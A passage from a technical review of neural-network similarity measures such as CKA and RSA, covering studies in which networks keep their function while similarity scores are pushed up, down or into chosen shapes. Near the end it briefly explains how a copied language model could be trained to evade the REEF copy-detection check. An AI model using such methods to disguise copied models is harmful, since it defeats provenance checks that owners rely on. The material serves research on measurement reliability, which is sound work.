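This is partly because the task is small. A least-squares solution can keep all four inputs linearly independent in its hidden layer, and regression from that layer can then reproduce any activations for the same inputs. A minimum-norm layer for two outputs has at most two dimensions, so regression from it can't reproduce arbitrary activations. The advantage would be smaller with thousands of inputs, and Braun and colleagues say that exact outcomes depend on the task and settings.

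RSA gave similar results. The correlation fluctuated unpredictably over time when at least one network was a least-squares solution, both within and across functions, and stayed constant when both were minimum-norm solutions. Large swings are expected because each correlation compares only six distances, one for each pair of the four inputs. The constant correlation is the more reliable finding because it follows from the proof that each minimum-norm type has a single table.

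They also trained a linear decoder on a network's initial hidden activations and kept it fixed as the network moved through the set of solutions. The decoder's error rose quickly, although the network's outputs on the training data never changed. A fixed classifier failed similarly on the toy networks A and C.

### Elephants in a nonlinear network

Nobody has a complete description of the optimal weights for general nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues relied on examples. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLUs to classify images of handwritten digits from MNIST. Then they optimised its weights so that the hidden activations for 1,024 training images together resembled a picture of two elephants, while requiring the predicted label of every training image to stay the same.

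This result is weaker than the linear one because it requires only the labels to stay the same, not the outputs. A label doesn't change as long as the same one of the ten outputs is largest, so the other nine values can vary below it. Braun and colleagues also ran a stricter version, using only changes that leave the outputs identical. They rescaled units, inserted extra units with random incoming weights and zero outgoing weights, and duplicated units while halving the outgoing weights of both copies. These changes replaced the trained network's structured similarity table with one that no longer reflected the task. The stricter version did not produce an elephant, but losing the task structure is enough to cause a misleadingly low similarity score.

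### Noise that the readout ignores

The ignored unit that made subset translation harmless could also output pure noise. Qian and Pehlevan (2025) encountered this problem in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*. They wanted to train recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another over time, to solve a task differently from a reference network by penalising similarity to it. They realised that a network could evade a CKA penalty by copying the reference solution into a few dimensions and filling the rest with irrelevant activity.

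Their model of the loophole has a reference representation $X$ of *n* inputs that occupies *k* dimensions. The copy contains the same *k* dimensions, rotated, plus many units of independent noise. When the noise is very strong and there are many more noise units than inputs, the copy's table of inner products approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, because every input resembles only itself. The CKA is then the cosine between $XX^\top$ and the identity:

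$$\mathrm{CKA}\to\frac{nV}{\sqrt n\cdot nV/\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}}=\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{PR}}{n}}$$

where $V$ is the total variance and PR the participation ratio of the reference. Qian and Pehlevan state the result as a bound of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, which follows because the participation ratio can't exceed *k*. With a participation ratio of 25 and 10,000 inputs, the limit is 0.05. With only 1,000 noise units, it is lower still, at about 0.015.

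Noise spread over many units has to be strong to have this effect, but concentrated noise doesn't. If a single ignored unit carries noise with *s* times the layer's total variance, the covariance formula gives

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+s^2\,\mathrm{PR}}}$$

For a participation ratio of 25, noise with a third of the total variance lowers the score to about 0.51, and noise with variance equal to the total lowers it to 0.20. The other units do not change.

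Qian and Pehlevan's conclusion that RSA also falls in proportion to 1/*n* doesn't follow from their derivation. The version they analyse takes the cosine of two tables of squared distances without centring them, and their final expression is the mean of the original distances divided by their root mean square. That ratio doesn't shrink as inputs are added. The usual form of RSA correlates the tables, and it does fall, because subtracting the mean leaves only random fluctuations in the noisy network's distances.

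Regression scores depend on the direction of prediction. Predicting the noisy copy from the reference gives an $R^2$ of about *k*/*n*, while predicting the reference from the noisy copy gives exactly 1, because the copy still contains all the information in the reference. Qian and Pehlevan therefore penalised networks from which the reference could be predicted. On three memory and integration tasks from neuroscience, this produced networks that held information in oscillating activity, whereas ordinary training produced steady states. The new networks mostly performed somewhat worse under the training conditions and sometimes better under heavy noise, so they did not compute quite the same function. A low CKA score can't distinguish such a network from a padded copy of the reference, but regression can if it predicts the reference from the network.

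### Duplicated features

Duplicating a unit can lower the score without adding noise or idle units. In the earlier layer of 100 uncorrelated units, one unit can be replaced with 100 identical copies, each with a hundredth of the original outgoing weights, without changing the outputs. In the table of inner products, the 100 copies contribute exactly as much as one unit with ten times the activation, so the CKA is again 0.20. As the number of copies grows, the CKA approaches the duplicated unit's variance divided by $\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$. This limit is 0.1 here, but it can be arbitrarily close to zero if the duplicated feature originally made up a tiny part of a layer with many features. Duplicating every unit equally has no effect, since it only multiplies the table by a constant.

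Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, treat duplicated features as the basic reason two networks with the same features can have very different RSA and CKA scores. They note that neuroscience experiments can produce the same effect unintentionally, because electrodes sample some parts of a brain area more densely than others. This gives the features found there extra weight in the table, much as extra copies would. Linear regression can compensate by giving each copy a smaller weight.

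### Which pressures fix the representation

If a function can be computed with almost any representation, it is puzzling that trained networks so often have representations that reflect their task. Braun and colleagues looked for an advantage that would favour such representations. They ruled out two possibilities and found a third.

A network's hidden activations on one dataset don't indicate how well it will generalise to another. Among the optimal solutions for the first dataset, those with the smallest error on the second differ from the rest only in how they treat input directions absent from the first. Their hidden activations on the first dataset can still be almost anything.

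Robustness to noisy inputs fails too. If independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ affects the inputs, the expected loss is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\|W_2W_1\|_F^2+\text{constant}$$

This depends only on the product of the weights. It favours least-squares solutions, which include the elephant.

Noise in the weights themselves does constrain the representation. With noise scaled suitably in each layer, the expected loss is proportional to

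$$\|W_1X\|_F^2+\|W_2\|_F^2+\text{constant}$$

where $W_1X$ contains the hidden activations for the training inputs. The first term arises because activations multiply any error in the readout weights, and the second because the readout weights multiply any error in the first layer. This sum is exactly what minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise, so they alone are the most robust, and their similarity table is unique. In the opening example, errors in the rescaled unit's outgoing weights do 100 times as much damage to the squared error as before. The rescaled network is identical in function and more fragile.

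ReLU networks trained on MNIST from eight random initializations behaved largely as the linear theory predicts. Noise in the weights raised test error faster in networks with rescaled, idle or duplicated units than in the originals. The effect was smaller for duplication because the noise partly averages out across the copies. This smaller effect is a weak spot in this reply, since duplication can lower CKA as much as rescaling can.

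How often this pressure operates in real training is uncertain. Few people add noise to weights during training, but weight decay and gradient descent from small initial weights both favour solutions of small norm. Braun and colleagues suggest that such inductive biases, rather than a general principle, explain why representations agree as often as they do. They conclude that functional and representational similarity can't be assumed to coincide without an explicit reason. The 0.78 in the copying example shows that networks under slightly different pressures may still disagree.

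### Minimal solutions to hard tasks

Yamins and Nayebi give a more ambitious reply. They start from an informal principle in earlier work by Cao and Yamins, that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions are more likely to be alike. They make this principle precise for networks with ReLUs or with softplus units, which are a smooth version of the ReLU.

Layers in two networks are weakly aligned if an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) turns one network's activations, taken before the nonlinear function, into the other's without losing information. They are strongly aligned if their units match one to one, up to rescaling. One theorem states that if two adjacent layers are weakly aligned, every "used" unit in the earlier layer is strongly aligned. A ReLU counts as used if its input crosses zero for some of the task's inputs and the next layer gives its output a nonzero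 weight.

The argument rests on the kink in the ReLU. Suppose the next layer computes ReLU($z_1$) + ReLU($z_2$) from two hidden units. The slope of this sum changes abruptly along the lines $z_1=0$ and $z_2=0$, so each line identifies one unit. If a second network's units respond to $z_1+z_2$ and $z_1-z_2$, the slope changes along the diagonals instead. An affine map can stretch or tilt the activations, but it can't create or remove a kink. So if affine maps relate the two networks both before and after the nonlinearity, their kinks must coincide, and so must their units.

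The second theorem assumes that two networks are weakly aligned only at their final layer, not at every layer. If each layer is also "minimal", meaning that its units compute distinct functions with no redundancy, then alignment at the final layer implies alignment at each earlier layer in turn, except for a set of weights of measure zero. Yamins and Nayebi call this process zippering.

Rescaling and duplication can greatly change the raw CKA and RSA scores between two such networks. To correct for this, Yamins and Nayebi normalise each distinct feature to length 1, count it once however many copies exist, drop the unused units, and average the resulting tables. Two networks that satisfy the first theorem's conditions without redundancy then have identical tables and an RSA score of 1. Yamins and Nayebi report analogous results for linear CKA. In the examples above, this correction undoes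 the factor of 10, merges the 100 copies and discards the noise unit.

This doesn't contradict Braun and colleagues. A linear network has no kinks, so the theorems don't cover it. In the ReLU network, the exact changes that Braun and colleagues made to the hidden layer are the redundancies and rescalings that the corrected table removes. The zippering theorem doesn't cover the two-elephant network because it requires an affine map between the final layers' values, and that network preserves only predicted labels. The theorem also guarantees nothing about two classifiers that are only equally accurate.

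The correction gives the same weight to a feature that barely affects the output as to one the network depends on. A second version weights features by how strongly the readout uses them relative to how hard they are to produce, but that weighting depends on the choice of norm. Both versions require the network's weights to determine which units are used, and brain recordings don't provide those weights.

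### How demanding "hard" and "minimal" are

Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty for a given layer by $m$, the smallest number of used units with which a network of the same architecture could reach a given loss. If the layer has $d$ units, the first theorem guarantees that at least a fraction $m/d$ of them match, which is very little when the task needs few units. For example, if 100 hidden units were enough to reach the loss of the 1,024-unit MNIST network, the theorem would guarantee a match for only about a tenth of its units.

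Yamins and Nayebi argue that $m/d$ is often moderate or high in modern networks. Layer widths are modest compared with the breadth of tasks like image recognition or predicting text, and larger language models keep achieving lower loss, which suggests that they use the extra capacity. This evidence doesn't measure the ratio, because scaling results show that smaller trained networks do worse, while $m$ refers to the best network that could exist with that many used units, which training may never find. They acknowledge that estimating the ratio would take experiments such as pruning units or retraining with narrower layers.

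Minimality is also untested. Yamins and Nayebi say that future work must check it, along with the assumption that training doesn't steer networks towards the exceptional weights where zippering fails. Some evidence they cite suggests that real networks are some way from minimal. Thobani and colleagues compared image classifiers trained from different random starting weights and found them close to linear alignment before each nonlinearity and much less aligned after it. Yamins and Nayebi read this as a sign that the nonlinearities matter. But if the units matched one to one up to positive rescaling, the layers would be as well aligned after a ReLU as before it. The gap suggests that many units in these networks don't match, presumably because each network also carries variation of its own that the next layer discards.

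The version of the zippering theorem that allows for error shows how much the ideal conditions matter. The guaranteed fraction of matching units is

$$1-\frac{e^2\prod_\ell L_\ell^2}{(1-\theta)^2\,d}$$

where *e* is the mismatch at the final layer, $\theta$ the required closeness of a match, and each $L_\ell$ the factor by which the mismatch can grow when passing back through a layer. Nobody has calculated these factors for a standard architecture. If each were 2, ten layers would multiply $e^2$ by about a million. For a layer of 1,000 units and $\theta=0.9$, the bound would then guarantee nothing unless *e* were below about 0.003. Networks could still align much better than the bound requires, but the theorem wouldn't be the reason to believe it.

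In transformers, unit-by-unit matching holds within the attention and feedforward parts of each block but not in the residual stream, the running sum that every block reads from and adds to. Weak alignment spreads through the residual stream, but the stream's individual coordinates have no special status, so a correction that rescales and counts individual units does not work there.

The theorems are also new. Yamins and Nayebi credit ChatGPT-5.5 Pro with key ideas for the zippering proofs, which they say they verified themselves. The theorems concern two solutions to the same task, so they don't extend to the Platonic representation hypothesis, a broader claim about networks trained on different kinds of data.

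## Trained networks optimised to produce a chosen score

Training can produce misleading representations even if nobody specifies what they should look like. Davari and colleagues chose the CKA values they wanted between the layers of trained image classifiers, then trained the classifiers further with those values as part of the objective. The resulting CKA values were close to the chosen ones, and most of the networks classified images almost as accurately as before.

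The chosen values formed a CKA map, a grid of the CKA between every pair of layers in a network. Researchers use these maps to study how architectures differ. Earlier work had found that the CKA between the first and last layers of a well-trained network is usually low, so a high value there would look like a sign that the network works unusually.

### Training towards a target map

The main test case was a nine-layer convolutional network. Davari and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs (passes through the training images), after which it labelled 85.9% of the test images correctly. They then trained it for 30 more epochs to minimise

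$$\mathcal L_{\text{distill}}+\lambda\sum_{i,j}\ln\cosh\left(M_{ij}-M_{ij}^{\text{target}}\right)$$

The distillation loss $\mathcal L_{\text{distill}}$ penalises the network when its outputs differ from those of the original trained version. $M_{ij}$ is the current CKA between layers *i* and *j*, and $M_{ij}^{\text{target}}$ is the value the researchers want. For small differences, ln cosh is about half the square of the difference.

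The weight $\lambda$ balances the two goals. It starts at 500 and changes during training. At each step, the procedure compares the network's accuracy on validation images with its original accuracy. If accuracy has dropped by more than a fixed tolerance, the procedure multiplies $\lambda$ by 0.8, which puts more weight on the outputs. Otherwise it divides $\lambda$ by 0.8, which puts more weight on the map.

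This rule raises $\lambda$ as long as accuracy does not drop too far. Ten such steps in a row take it from 500 to about 4,700. The network therefore tends to move towards the target map until its accuracy loss reaches the tolerance, so the small accuracy losses in the results partly reflect the tolerance that Davari and colleagues chose.

They optimised the map on the training images and measured the results on test images. They also computed CKA in small batches with the estimator used in debiased CKA, so the bias this estimator removes doesn't explain the results.

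### Raising scores is cheap, lowering them costs more

Davari and colleagues tried three targets: a high CKA between the first and last layers, a high CKA between all layers, and a low CKA between all layers. They repeated the experiment with RBF CKA at three bandwidths and with a small vision transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches. The table gives the test accuracies in percent.

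| Network and score | Original | First and last layers similar | All layers similar | All layers dissimilar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, linear CKA | 85.9 | 85.4 | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| Convolutional, RBF CKA, 0.2 × median distance | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.4 | 85.3 |
| Convolutional, RBF CKA, 0.4 × median distance | 85.9 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 81.7 |
| Convolutional, RBF CKA, 0.8 × median distance | 85.9 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 84.3 |
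| Vision transformer | 88.7 | 88.3 | 88.5 | 85.2 |

Making layers similar never reduced accuracy by more than 0.6 percentage points. Making them all dissimilar reduced it by 0.5 points with linear CKA on the convolutional network, but by 3.5 points on the vision transformer and 4.2 points with the middle RBF bandwidth. The transformer's error rate rose from 11.3% to 14.8%, an increase of almost a third, so Davari and colleagues understate the loss when they describe it as minimal.

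The transformer's architecture probably explains part of the difference. To make every pair of blocks dissimilar, each block must add enough to the residual stream to outweigh what was already there, and later blocks must still be able to extract the useful information. A plain convolutional network has no residual stream, so it can replace its representation at each layer.

For RBF CKA, Davari and colleagues claim success only where the CKA values are meaningful, which probably excludes the narrowest kernel.

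The results for the first and last layers contradict the earlier finding less directly than Davari and colleagues suggest. That finding describes what ordinary training produces. The manipulated networks show that a network can reach the same accuracy with a different CKA map, so the task doesn't require low CKA between early and late layers.

### Christmas trees and thin networks

To show how freely they could choose the map, Davari and colleagues drew target maps in the shape of a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword. The network's maps came to resemble all five drawings closely, with test accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. They kept the accuracy tolerance small here and found that a larger tolerance gave a closer match to the drawing but lowered accuracy.

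Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith reported in 2021 that very wide or deep networks have a "block structure" in their CKA maps, a large group of late layers that are all highly similar to one another. Davari and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-34, a 34-layer image classifier with skip connections, with two, four and five times the usual number of channels. They then trained each wider network for 15 more epochs to make its map match that of the ordinary-width network. The block structure disappeared, and the maps became nearly identical to the ordinary-width network's. Accuracy went from 93.9% to 93.3% at double width, 93.7% to 94.1% at four times the width, and 93.7% to 93.2% at five times.

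The same experiment shows a larger accuracy gap in simpler convolutional networks, whose accuracy depends more on width. The thin network got 85.9% of test images right, and the network ten times as wide got 92.3%. After the wide network was optimised to match the thin one's CKA map, it still got 92.0%. Two networks can therefore have much the same CKA map even though one is six points more accurate.

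Davari and colleagues also checked whether the new maps were specific to CIFAR-10. They passed images from Patch Camelyon, a set of microscope scans of lymph node tissue, through the ResNet-34 networks without further optimisation. The wide networks' maps still resembled the thin network's map on the same scans. The optimisation had therefore changed how the networks process images in general, not just photographs like those in the training set.

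### How the optimisation raised the scores

The loss specifies the scores but not how to reach them. Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of a convolutional network they had optimised to make all its layers score as similar. A group of points from a single class had moved far from all the others. The first principal component ran from roughly −40 to 40 in the original network and to about 150 in the manipulated one. This change is a subset translation.

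Davari and colleagues say that this agrees with their theory, but their theorem describes how a subset translation lowers CKA, whereas this network was trained to raise it. The two are consistent if the same inputs move in several layers. After a large move, a layer's table of inner products depends almost entirely on which inputs moved. If the same inputs move far in two layers, their tables become nearly identical and the CKA between them approaches 1.

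A small calculation shows how little movement this requires. Take two layers with equal total variance $V$ whose activations are completely uncorrelated, so that their CKA is 0. Now move the same fraction *f* of the inputs a distance *c* in both layers, each along a direction that the layer wasn't using, and suppose that the moved inputs were otherwise typical. By the covariance formula,

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{B^2}{A^2+B^2},\qquad A=\frac{V}{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}}},\qquad B=c^2f(1-f)$$

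When the participation ratio is 25, moving 5% of the inputs by three typical activation lengths raises the CKA from 0 to 0.82, and moving them by five raises it to 0.97, even though the two layers' representations of the other 95% have nothing in common.

Moving part of one class away from the others also need not reduce a classifier's accuracy, because the output layer can still label the moved points correctly and may even become more confident. Davari and colleagues plotted only one manipulated network, so it isn't clear whether the optimisation used the same mechanism for the other targets. The goblin-shaped target requires some pairs of layers to be similar and others not, which displacing a single group of points in every layer can't achieve.

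### Equal accuracy and equal outputs

The distillation loss was meant to preserve the network's original outputs, but the evidence that it did so is indirect. Davari and colleagues report accuracies, not how often the old and new networks gave an image the same label. Based on accuracy alone, the original network and the one with dissimilar layers could disagree on up to 28.7% of test images, although that much disagreement is very unlikely because training started from the original weights.

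The distillation loss may also have been looser than its name suggests. Davari and colleagues set its temperature to 0.2. The usual definition divides a network's outputs by the temperature before converting them to probabilities, so a temperature of 0.2 multiplies every difference between outputs by five. If the top label leads the next by 1, the odds between them are 148 to 1, compared with 2.7 to 1 at a temperature of 1. The loss therefore depends mostly on whether the top label stays the same and gives little weight to the other outputs.

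Replacing the distillation loss with ordinary training on the correct labels gave accuracies of 85.5%, 85.6% and 85.4% for the three targets, almost the same as before, although nothing now tied the network to its original outputs. A network can therefore reach a chosen map while simply learning the task, which makes the result more general. The accuracies are so similar that they can't show whether distillation preserved anything more than accuracy.

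Better evidence comes from images that the networks weren't trained on. CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 test images with corruptions such as fog, blur and noise. The original network averaged 66.0% accuracy across the corruptions, as did the network with all layers similar. The network with similar first and last layers averaged 65.7%, and the one with all layers dissimilar averaged 65.5%. Networks that solved the task in very different ways could easily have reacted differently to corrupted images, but these four had nearly the same average accuracy.

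Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring new ways*, measured whether networks with dissimilar representations make different mistakes. They wanted to build ensembles, which combine several networks' predictions to do better than any single network, but gain little if all the networks fail on the same images. They trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, then trained a second one with a penalty on its similarity to the first at a chosen layer. Their main penalty was based on regression rather than CKA. A linear map, trained at the same time, predicted the second network's activations from the first's, and the second network was penalised when those predictions were accurate.

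When Wald and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on similarity, middle layers easily became almost fully dissimilar as measured by linear CKA, although the effect faded in later layers. These networks classified 94.3% to 94.6% of images correctly, against 94.7% for networks trained without the penalty. Overlap in mistakes was measured with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two networks make the same mistakes only as often as chance would predict from their accuracies, and 1 if they are always right and wrong on the same images. Kappa fell from 0.52 to between 0.44 and 0.46, depending on the layer. The accuracy of an ensemble of two networks improved by at most 0.3 percentage points.

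Most of the overlap in mistakes therefore remained even though the middle of the network lost almost all of its similarity. This is less surprising because the penalty allows a network to keep all of the old network's features and add strong activity of its own, a loophole that Qian and Pehlevan closed by predicting in the opposite direction. Wald and colleagues leave open which features the dissimilar networks learn and whether the lower layers of one can still be joined to the upper layers of the other.

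### A penalty on CKA between language models

*Enhancing Diversity in Bayesian Deep Learning via Hyperspherical Energy Minimization of CKA* (2024) uses CKA itself as the penalty. It treats each network's centred table as a point on a sphere, and training lowers CKA by pushing the points apart. The researchers hope that networks with dissimilar tables will also behave differently.

In the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tried to train ensembles whose members extract different information from the same data, and got opposite results on two tasks. Yunis first tried to prevent each new network from using the main directions in the weights of earlier ones. CKA between the members was about as high as between networks trained separately from different random starting weights, which suggested that the new networks had found the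 same features in another arrangement. Yunis then penalised CKA directly.

The first network in each ensemble trains normally. Each later network processes every training batch alongside an earlier network chosen at random for that batch. The average linear CKA between the two networks' matching middle layers, multiplied by a coefficient, is added to the later network's loss. Comparing it with all earlier networks on every batch would have been better in principle but would have taken too much memory or disk space.

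The CKA penalty improved accuracy on image classification. Yunis trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks on small versions of ImageNet photographs, using only 10 of the 1,000 classes to save time. A linear classifier then used the ensemble's features to classify images from a different dataset, CIFAR-100. Its accuracy was 29.8% with ten separately trained networks, 35.7% with ten CKA-penalised networks, and 25.1% with a single network four times as wide. Yunis reports the best setting from a search over layers and coefficients, which may overstate the benefit somewhat, but the gain over separately trained networks is many times larger than the variation between five repeated runs.

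The language models were small eight-layer transformers trained on a dataset of simple stories. Yunis compared ensembles of six by their prediction loss on Simple English Wikipedia, which has similar vocabulary but different topics. The separately trained ensemble had a loss of 7.68 and the CKA-penalised one had a loss of 7.69, while losses varied by about 0.03 between runs. The penalty lowered the CKA between the models' activations but didn't improve the ensemble.

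Yunis suspected that the way CKA was calculated was at fault. Each sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) counted as one input, so a table covered only 64 inputs, each described by 256 × 768 = 196,608 numbers. With so many numbers per input, a network could lower the score by rearranging information among the tokens, without learning anything new. The plain version of CKA that Yunis used would also give two unrelated random representations of this size a score above 0.999, by the approximation from Murphy and colleagues. The penalty therefore falls on any representation that spreads its variance over many directions, and a network can reduce the penalty by concentrating its variance in a few.

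Yunis tried four alternatives:

| Version of the penalty | Loss on Simple English Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Separately trained models, no penalty | 7.68 |
| Original CKA penalty | 7.69 |
| Only the most similar pair of layers | 7.71 |
| Activations pooled over each sequence | 7.72 |
| Every token treated as a separate input | 7.69 |
| Activations projected onto a few random directions | 7.71 |

Treating every token as a separate input gives a table with 16,384 rows, which removes most of the bias. This still didn't help, so the number of inputs can't be the whole explanation.

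### Low similarity of activations, high similarity of gradients

Yunis then compared the gradients of the prediction loss at each layer, which measure how the loss would respond to small changes at that layer. In the language models, the CKA between two networks' gradients stayed as high as it was without the penalty, although the CKA between their activations was low. In the image classifiers, the penalty lowered both CKA scores. Yunis concluded that the language models had satisfied the penalty while leaving their predictions essentially unchanged.

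The loopholes from the previous section would produce this pattern. If a network adds strong activity that later layers ignore, the gradient with respect to that activity is zero, so the gradients' table doesn't change. Scaling up one of 100 equal units by a factor of 10 lowered the CKA between activations to 0.20, but it only makes that unit's gradients ten times smaller. If all the gradients were uncorrelated and equally variable before, the CKA between gradients is still about 0.995. Yunis doesn't identify what the language models did, so the match is only suggestive.

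I think it's plausible that the penalty was evaded, but the case is weaker than the thesis suggests. The gradient comparison also uses CKA, so a few large values can dominate its score. Two quite different language models may score high only because both have large gradients on the same difficult passages. Measuring directly how often the models predict the same next token would have been more convincing.

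The loss on Wikipedia is also inconclusive. A loss of 7.68 means that the ensemble was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2,200 equally likely tokens, so these models predicted that text very poorly with or without the penalty. Yunis also tried several methods that act directly on the models' predictions, such as rewarding disagreement or giving more weight to tokens that an earlier model got wrong. Their losses were between 7.65 and 7.69, again no real improvement over separate training. Because these methods failed too, the penalty's failure doesn't have to be explained by its leaving the outputs unchanged.

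Yunis attributes the difference between the two tasks to spare capacity. A classifier with ten classes can represent its images in many different ways and still classify them correctly. A language model needs much more of its capacity for the task and never reaches zero error, so it has less room for a truly different solution, and a superficial change is the easier way to reduce the penalty. This is a reasonable guess, but the experiments also differed in architecture, data and evaluation method, and nobody has varied task difficulty while keeping the rest fixed.

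### Larger models

All of these networks are small by current standards. Davari and colleagues trained their convolutional networks and vision transformer on CIFAR-10, and Yunis's language models had eight layers. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of the 2022 experiment on a large language model. Larger models have more units and more unused directions, which should make a chosen score easier to reach. But the vision transformer lost more accuracy than the convolutional network when its layers had to become dissimilar, and large language models may do the same because they also have a residual stream.

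Some researchers use CKA to detect copied models. One method, REEF, compares the intermediate representations of two language models to judge whether one derives from the other. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tested REEF on the base and instruction-trained versions of seven model families, using models that nobody had tried to disguise. With debiased CKA, versions of the same model scored 0.801 on average, and unrelated models scored 0.646. Someone who wanted to hide a copy could train it to reproduce the original's outputs while penalising its CKA with the original, which is nearly the procedure that Davari and colleagues used. Lowering the score by about 0.15 would be enough to make the copy look like an average unrelated model.

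## High scores between representations that share little

Davari and colleagues used a special training objective to give dissimilar layers high similarity scores, but representations with little in common can also score high without one. Researchers have found high scores between networks that learned different things from the same images, and between a representation and a copy stripped of useful information. Noise can also score high if it is fitted to brain recordings, or even without fitting if there are too few inputs. Several of these studies use a probe, a linear classifier trained to predict some piece of information from the activations, to judge how much two representations have in common.

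### Trained, memorising and untrained networks

Davari and colleagues compared three versions of a nine-layer convolutional network. They trained one on CIFAR-10 with the correct labels for 100 epochs, and another on the same images with random labels, which it could fit only by memorising. They left the third at its random starting weights. Only the network trained on the correct labels learned anything useful for classifying new photographs.

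Across five random seeds, the early layers of this network had a high CKA with the early layers of both other versions. The scores were high whether or not the networks started from the same random weights, so a common starting point doesn't explain them. Davari and colleagues used the estimator behind debiased CKA for this comparison, so a shortage of inputs doesn't explain the high scores either.

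They give two reasons to think that the early layers still differ. The filters (the small patterns of weights that a convolutional layer slides over an image) look very different in the three networks, and probes on the first two layers reached different accuracies on the CIFAR-10 test images. The probes are better evidence, because two sets of filters can look different and still produce the same representation up to a rotation, and CKA should ignore rotations.

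A short calculation shows why untrained layers can score so high. Suppose a layer of $d$ units computes $Wx$, where the weights in $W$ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance $1/d$. For two inputs $x$ and $x'$, averaging over the random weights gives

$$\mathbb E\,\langle Wx,Wx'\rangle=\langle x,x'\rangle$$

When a layer has many units, the inner product in any one network stays close to this average, so the layer's table of inner products is almost the same as the table for the raw inputs. A second untrained layer with completely different weights has almost the same table, so the CKA between the two layers is close to 1. Adding a ReLU changes the average to another fixed function of the two inputs, which is also the same for both networks. Davari and colleagues' first layers had only 16 filters each, so the argument applies to them only roughly.

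Similarities among the inputs can still raise scores after training. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* describes an argument that early layers extract low-level features that can't clearly distinguish inputs, so each network's table of pairwise similarities mirrors the similarities among the inputs, even when the networks' features differ. The survey also cites a demonstration in which two random networks scored higher on both RSA and CKA than two networks trained for the same task.

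It also cites evidence that CKA can overestimate similarity when features occur together in the data. If every photograph of a ship has a blue background, a network that represents ships and a network that represents blue have the same table on those photographs. The two networks would respond differently to a picture of a ship in dry dock, where the background isn't blue.

One remedy is to adjust both tables for the similarities among the inputs. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) made this adjustment for two randomly initialised ResNets, and their score fell to 0.43. A pretrained network and its fine-tuned version kept a much higher score. However, the adjustment also discounts input structure that a network has learned to preserve.

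The high scores probably reflect a real similarity in geometry, because the early layers of the three networks seem to arrange the images in similar ways along the directions of largest variance. But an untrained network does this too, so a high score between the early layers of two trained networks is evidence that they learned the same thing only if it exceeds the score that untrained networks get on the same inputs.

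### Deleting information that a probe needs

The networks in that comparison differ in many ways. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, ran a more controlled test by removing known parts of a single representation. They used BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 768 units, and a probe that classifies the sentiment of sentences from film reviews. They deleted principal components from a layer's activations, smallest first, and tracked the probe's accuracy and the similarity between the altered copy and the original.

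The damage counted as detectable once the measured difference exceeded the average difference between two BERT models trained from different random seeds. This threshold is sensible, since most researchers regard two such models as essentially alike.

In BERT's last layer, CKA did not cross this line until 97% of the components (about 745 of 768) had been removed. By then the probe's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63%. Guessing gives 50%, so the layer had lost more than half of its advantage over chance, but CKA still scored it as closer to the original than another BERT would be. Procrustes analysis crossed its line with 85% of the components removed, when accuracy was 70%, and a weighted form of CCA with 55% removed, when accuracy was 75%.

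The component formula for CKA explains the delay. If a copy keeps the *k* largest components exactly and loses the rest, the formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i\le k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}}$$

Suppose the variance of the *i*-th of 768 components is proportional to 1/*i*. Keeping only the top 23 removes about 48% of the total variance, but CKA between the original and reduced representations is still 0.99. Procrustes analysis gives the small components more weight, and the corresponding cosine is 0.72.

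This weighting also has an advantage. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained from different starting weights share mainly their large components, so a measure that gives much weight to the small ones will rate the representations from two training runs as different. Ding and colleagues saw this with weighted CCA, which placed layer 7 of one BERT further from layer 7 of another than from any other layer of its own network. CKA did not have this problem, and it distinguished layer 7 of the second network from layers 4 and 10 of the first.

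The dispute is therefore about what low-variance directions contain. If they hold only noise from the training run, CKA should discount them. But some of them carry usable information about sentiment in BERT's last layer, as the probe shows, and a measure that ignores them can't detect their loss.

Ding and colleagues then tested whether CKA at least ranks degrees of damage correctly. They took ten BERT models trained from different seeds and made 14 versions of each, with between 0 and 767 components deleted. On a sentiment task, the rank correlation between CKA distance from the best version and loss in probe accuracy was 0.75, compared with 0.91 when they varied layer depth instead. CKA therefore does respond to deletion, but more weakly than to depth.

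The researchers deleted the components by hand and did not show that separately trained networks differ in this way. The probe also measures what a new classifier can extract, which may not be what BERT itself uses, since BERT was trained to predict text, not sentiment. Still, the result shows that a high CKA score doesn't guarantee that two representations support the same linear classifications.

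### Turning noise into a high score

Instead of damaging a good representation, Cloos and colleagues started with noise and improved its score. They wanted to know how high a score has to be before a dataset contains the same task information as a brain recording. They used five sets of electrode recordings from monkeys, each with something for a probe to decode:

| Recording | Brain area | What the probe decodes |
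|---|---|---|
| Mante, 2013 | Prefrontal cortex | Whether the monkey had to attend to colour or motion |
| Siegel, 2015 | Frontal eye field | The same |
| Hatsopoulos, 2007 | Primary motor cortex | Which of eight directions the monkey reached in |
| Majaj, 2015 | Inferior temporal cortex | Which of eight object categories the monkey saw |
| Freeman, 2013 | Visual areas V1 and V2 | Whether the image was a texture or noise |

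For each recording, they filled a matrix of the same size with independent Gaussian noise. A score such as CKA changes smoothly with every number in this matrix, so its gradient gives the direction to change each number to raise the score. They updated the matrix repeatedly with Adam, a standard optimisation method, until the score was close to 1. The procedure used no network and no task labels.

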